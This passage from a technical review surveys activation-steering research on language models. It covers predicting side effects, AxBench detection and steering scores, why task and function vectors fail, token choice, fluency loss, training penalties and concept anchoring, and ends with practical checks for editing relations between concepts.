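Cosine similarity can't predict side effects much better, because it has the same value whichever of the two concepts is steered, while the side effects differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among concept pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

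Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating what the later layers do to the vector. They used ordinary text to fit a matrix W that predicts a later layer's hidden state from the edited layer's. The forecast for a second behaviour is then

r · (W v)

where r is a probe for that behaviour at the later layer. Swapping the two behaviours changes both v and r, so the forecast can differ by direction. Among the effects it ranked as largest, the method predicted the sign correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common sign was right in 50% to 58%.

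The two experiments edited and measured different things, which may explain why cosine worked so much better in one of them. Kozlowski and Boutyline edited one word and read the next token. Ong and colleagues edited every token and scored whole replies, so an early change could affect everything the model wrote afterwards. A single contrast between longer, more elaborate replies and shorter ones accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of their edits. A triplet test is closer to the single-word experiment, so cosine is a reasonable first estimate of which triplets an edit will disturb.

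### Good detection with poor control

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They had another language model write passages containing each concept, and trained the methods on 144 examples per concept.

The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.50. For steering, the models replied to ordinary instructions, and a judge model gave each reply 0 to 2 points for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

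3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which penalises a low mark on any of the three. Marks of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.5.

| Method | Detection, both models | Steering, both models | Steering, Gemma-2-2B (layer 10 / layer 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 / 0.178 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 / 0.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 / 0.509 |
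| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 / 0.731 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 / 0.151 |

Difference in means had the highest average for detection, though its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for detection and steering together. In Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at layer 10, but it fell well behind in the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07.

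A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so hidden states added little beyond the vocabulary of the passages. The prompting score for detection came from the separate judge model, not from Gemma. The steering scores have limited bearing on base models, because a third of the marks depend on following instructions.

A simple example may explain the gap between 0.940 and 0.098 for the linear probe. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is c + n and the second is n, where c is the strength of a concept and n is something unrelated that varies widely between texts. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and reads c perfectly. But increasing the concept by one unit means adding (1, 0), while adding the probe's weights also lowers the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference in means gives the direction (1,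 0) as long as n has the same average in both sets of texts, which may be why it steered better than the probe.

Steering along a correct direction can also fail if the model doesn't use that direction for the answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how well concepts lined up with a model's output vectors. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the continent of a place had a peak score of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01, although a more flexible probe could read these concepts.

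### What a failed edit means

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In one part of the study, the models had to complete word pairs, such as a word and its antonym or a country and its capital. The researchers compressed solved examples into a vector, inserted it into a prompt without examples, and compared the accuracy with that of a five-example prompt.

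They tried two kinds of vector. Task vectors replace the whole hidden state, as in the size and kind experiment. Function vectors are sums of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens. The table shows how many combinations of model and task recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the five-example accuracy.

| Vector | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered |
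|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Da Silva and colleagues searched over the layer, the number of heads and the strength. They kept the best setting for each combination and had only 50 test pairs per task, so the figures after the search are optimistic. Even so, the vectors often failed on tasks the models could do when given examples. The best layer differed between models and tasks. On average, function vectors worked better in post-trained models than in base models, while task vectors worked worse. A success or failure in one small base model is therefore weak evidence about another.

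In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that many concepts had seemed impossible to steer only because of how researchers made the steering vectors. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 512 concepts, including fears, moods and types of expert. To make a vector for the fear of marriage, for example, they compared prompts that told the model to take on that fear with prompts that didn't.

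The result depended heavily on which token supplied the hidden states. Across four tokens from the end of the prompt, the share of fears the model could be steered towards ranged from 9.3% to 74.5%. The best token for fears was the worst one for moods. Steering with a fixed token from earlier work succeeded for 49.3% of concepts on average. Choosing the token at each layer by its attention to the added instruction raised this to 78.2%. The full method, which also gave the training prompts graded labels instead of yes-or-no ones, reached about 95%. The choice of layers mattered less in this model, where editing all of them worked best.

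These findings are compatible with those of Da Silva and colleagues, whose search more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90%. The tasks also differ, since producing the exact antonym of a word is stricter than writing in the style of a fearful person. But neither study supports treating a failed edit as evidence that a model lacks a concept. Given the results of Da Silva and colleagues, default settings are likely to fail often, even in a model that can do the task. The results of Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest that an edit may also fail because the vector came from the wrong token.

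A null result on triplets is more informative if another edit works on the same prompts. If replacing the anchor's whole hidden state changes the answer but a relatedness vector has no effect at any reasonable token, layer or strength, the problem is probably the vector. If the full replacement also fails, the test may not be able to detect any edit at that layer.

A wide search can also produce a false success. With 24 layers, 4 tokens and 5 strengths, there are 480 settings, and about 24 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The experimenter should test the chosen setting on new data, as when choosing the best layer.

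### Missing structure or lost fluency

If a careful search finds no useful edit in a small model, the model may have no direction that affects the judgment, or the edit may disrupt the model's text before it can change the concept.

An informal experiment with GPT-2, described in an online post, resembles the second case. A hobbyist made a fear direction from pairs of situations, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop and at the edge of a meadow. The direction separated ten new pairs at every layer. The hobbyist then added it while the model answered a question about reading a roommate's private messages. At a strength of 5, the model stayed on topic but invented a romantic betrayal. At 10 it repeated that it was confused, and at 15 that it was angry. Negative strengths broke the text immediately.

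The hobbyist suggests that GPT-2 has the direction but is too fragile for anyone to use that direction. The experiment tested one vector on a single question, and the post reports no comparison with random vectors. The frightening situations may also have shared a general sense of threat or novelty. The experiment shows what such a failure could look like but doesn't measure how common it is.

Other evidence suggests that small models aren't always harder to steer. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's study, edits along a scale affected Llama 3.2 3B about ten times as much as Llama 3.1 70B. In Wu and colleagues' tests, difference in means scored 0.297 and 0.178 at two layers of a 2-billion-parameter model, and 0.322 and 0.158 at two layers of a 9-billion-parameter model. Stronger vectors made both models worse at following instructions. None of these models is as small as GPT-2, so fragility could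 still be a problem below about a billion parameters.

Loss of fluency can't explain why the feature edits had weak effects in Pythia-70M and GPT-2, because Diera and Scherp measured those effects with a probe, which didn't require the models to generate text.

A triplet test can help distinguish between the two explanations because it needs only the probabilities of two words. If small doses shift the answer margin in the expected direction while cross-entropy on ordinary text hardly changes, the model has usable structure, even if larger doses make it repeat itself.

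Even successful edits can be far larger than the changes that occur in normal use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering vectors with the change in hidden state that the target task produces. A vector of that natural size had almost no effect in either of two models, while a conventional, much longer one changed the answer. In the Llama model, comparison vectors of the same length as the longer one did not have this effect, so length alone wasn't responsible. Experimenters should therefore report an edit's size relative to both the hidden state's total length and the natural difference between, say, the states for "car" and "street".

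### Changing distances by training

Researchers can also try to move concepts permanently by changing the model's weights. An unreviewed online report describes an attempt with the base model Pythia-1.4B. Its author trained the model on sentences with ambiguous words such as "bank" and "plant", and added a penalty when the average hidden states for a word's two senses were too similar at layer 12:

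total loss = prediction loss + α × similarity penalty

The reported cosine distance between the senses was 0.202 with α = 10, compared with 0.123 after training on the same sentences without the penalty. The report also lists these two numbers as percentages, so the absolute size of the change is uncertain, but the relative increase is 64% either way. Most of the increase was already present at α = 2, where the distance was 0.183. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, rose only from 21.1 to 22.6, so the model largely kept its general ability to predict text.

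The model's behaviour changed, but not consistently for the better. After a sentence about a wealthy investor who sat on a muddy bank to catch a fish, the model trained with the penalty continued with the fish, while the comparison model continued with a stock portfolio. After a sentence about a bank teller who went for a walk along the bank to watch the ducks, the comparison model stayed with the ducks, while the model trained with the penalty drifted away from the scene. The comparison model did better in all four cases where a sentence used a word in both senses.

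The author suspects that the penalty made some senses too dominant because the senses didn't appear equally often in the training sentences. The behavioural analysis covered only six of the 16 words used in training, those whose senses had separated most clearly. The author also didn't test relatedness judgments. A direct test would be to ask the model whether "bank" in each sentence is closer to "river" or "money", and measure whether the answer margin changes with the distance.

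Another approach, Sparse Concept Anchoring, gives a concept a fixed place while the model is still learning. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) tested it on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The inputs were colours, so this was not a language model. The researchers pulled examples labelled "red" towards one axis of the compressed representation, according to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the same work. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples needed a label.

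After training, the researchers removed the red component from the representation. The reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to about 0.28, close to the 0.25 they had expected. For other colours, the increase in error was proportional to the squared cosine with red, so a colour with a cosine of 0.6 would have about 0.36 times red's increase. The reconstruction of orange became somewhat worse, while those of purple and lime, which are at right angles to red, didn't change.

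Permanent removal was harder. When the researchers set the weights for the red axis to zero, this damaged cyan as well as red, because the network had also used that axis for other colours. They then trained a version that pushed all colours off the axis early on and let red return later. Zeroing the weights then damaged red, as expected, and left cyan unaffected.

The output changed predictably in this experiment, but the compressed representation had only four or five dimensions. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, where information could bypass the edited axis through other layers or tokens. Anchoring also fixes the position of one concept rather than the distance between two. No one has tested whether it could make a small language model treat car as closer to road than to bus.

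### Checks for reading or editing a relation

A difference in means is a sensible starting point for someone who only wants to read a relation, because it takes little compute and detected concepts well in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The word-count result in the same tests is another reason to compare hidden states with fixed word vectors.

Someone who wants to edit a relation should first try a prompt that states which kind of closeness to use or, for a base model, one that gives a few solved triplets. If the prompt works as well as the edit, the edit may still be useful for studying the model, but it is not a better way to control it.

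Before adding a steering vector, the experimenter can check how closely the differences between its paired training examples align with their average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when they aligned more closely. Even a low average cosine can overstate the alignment, because each difference is included in the average it is compared with. Ten differences of equal length, all at right angles to each other, would still have a cosine of 0.32 with their average. Comparing each difference with the average of the others avoids this problem.

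The next check is for overlap with other concepts. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) recommends computing the overlaps between all the steering directions before using any of them. The overlaps should be computed from the vectors that the experimenter will add, because probe directions for the same concepts can be almost at right angles to each other even when those vectors overlap.

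The test triplets should include some that the model initially gets right and some that it gets wrong. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in the base model Gemma-3-4B-PT, a vector made to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable. Suppose the margin for the correct option is +1 on one triplet and −1 on another. An edit that favours the correct option might change these margins to +1.5 and −0.5, while an edit that only makes the model more confident might change them to +1.5 and −1.5. Both edits have the same effect on the first triplet, so a test set containing only triplets the model already gets right wouldn't distinguish them.

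*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends checking strength, unrelated behaviour and general ability after an edit, which is much the same as the earlier criteria for a convincing edit. An edit to car should not change judgments about close neighbours such as bus or distant concepts such as spoon. Because side effects can differ by direction, a researcher who wants to know how closely a model ties car to bus should also edit bus and measure the effect on car.
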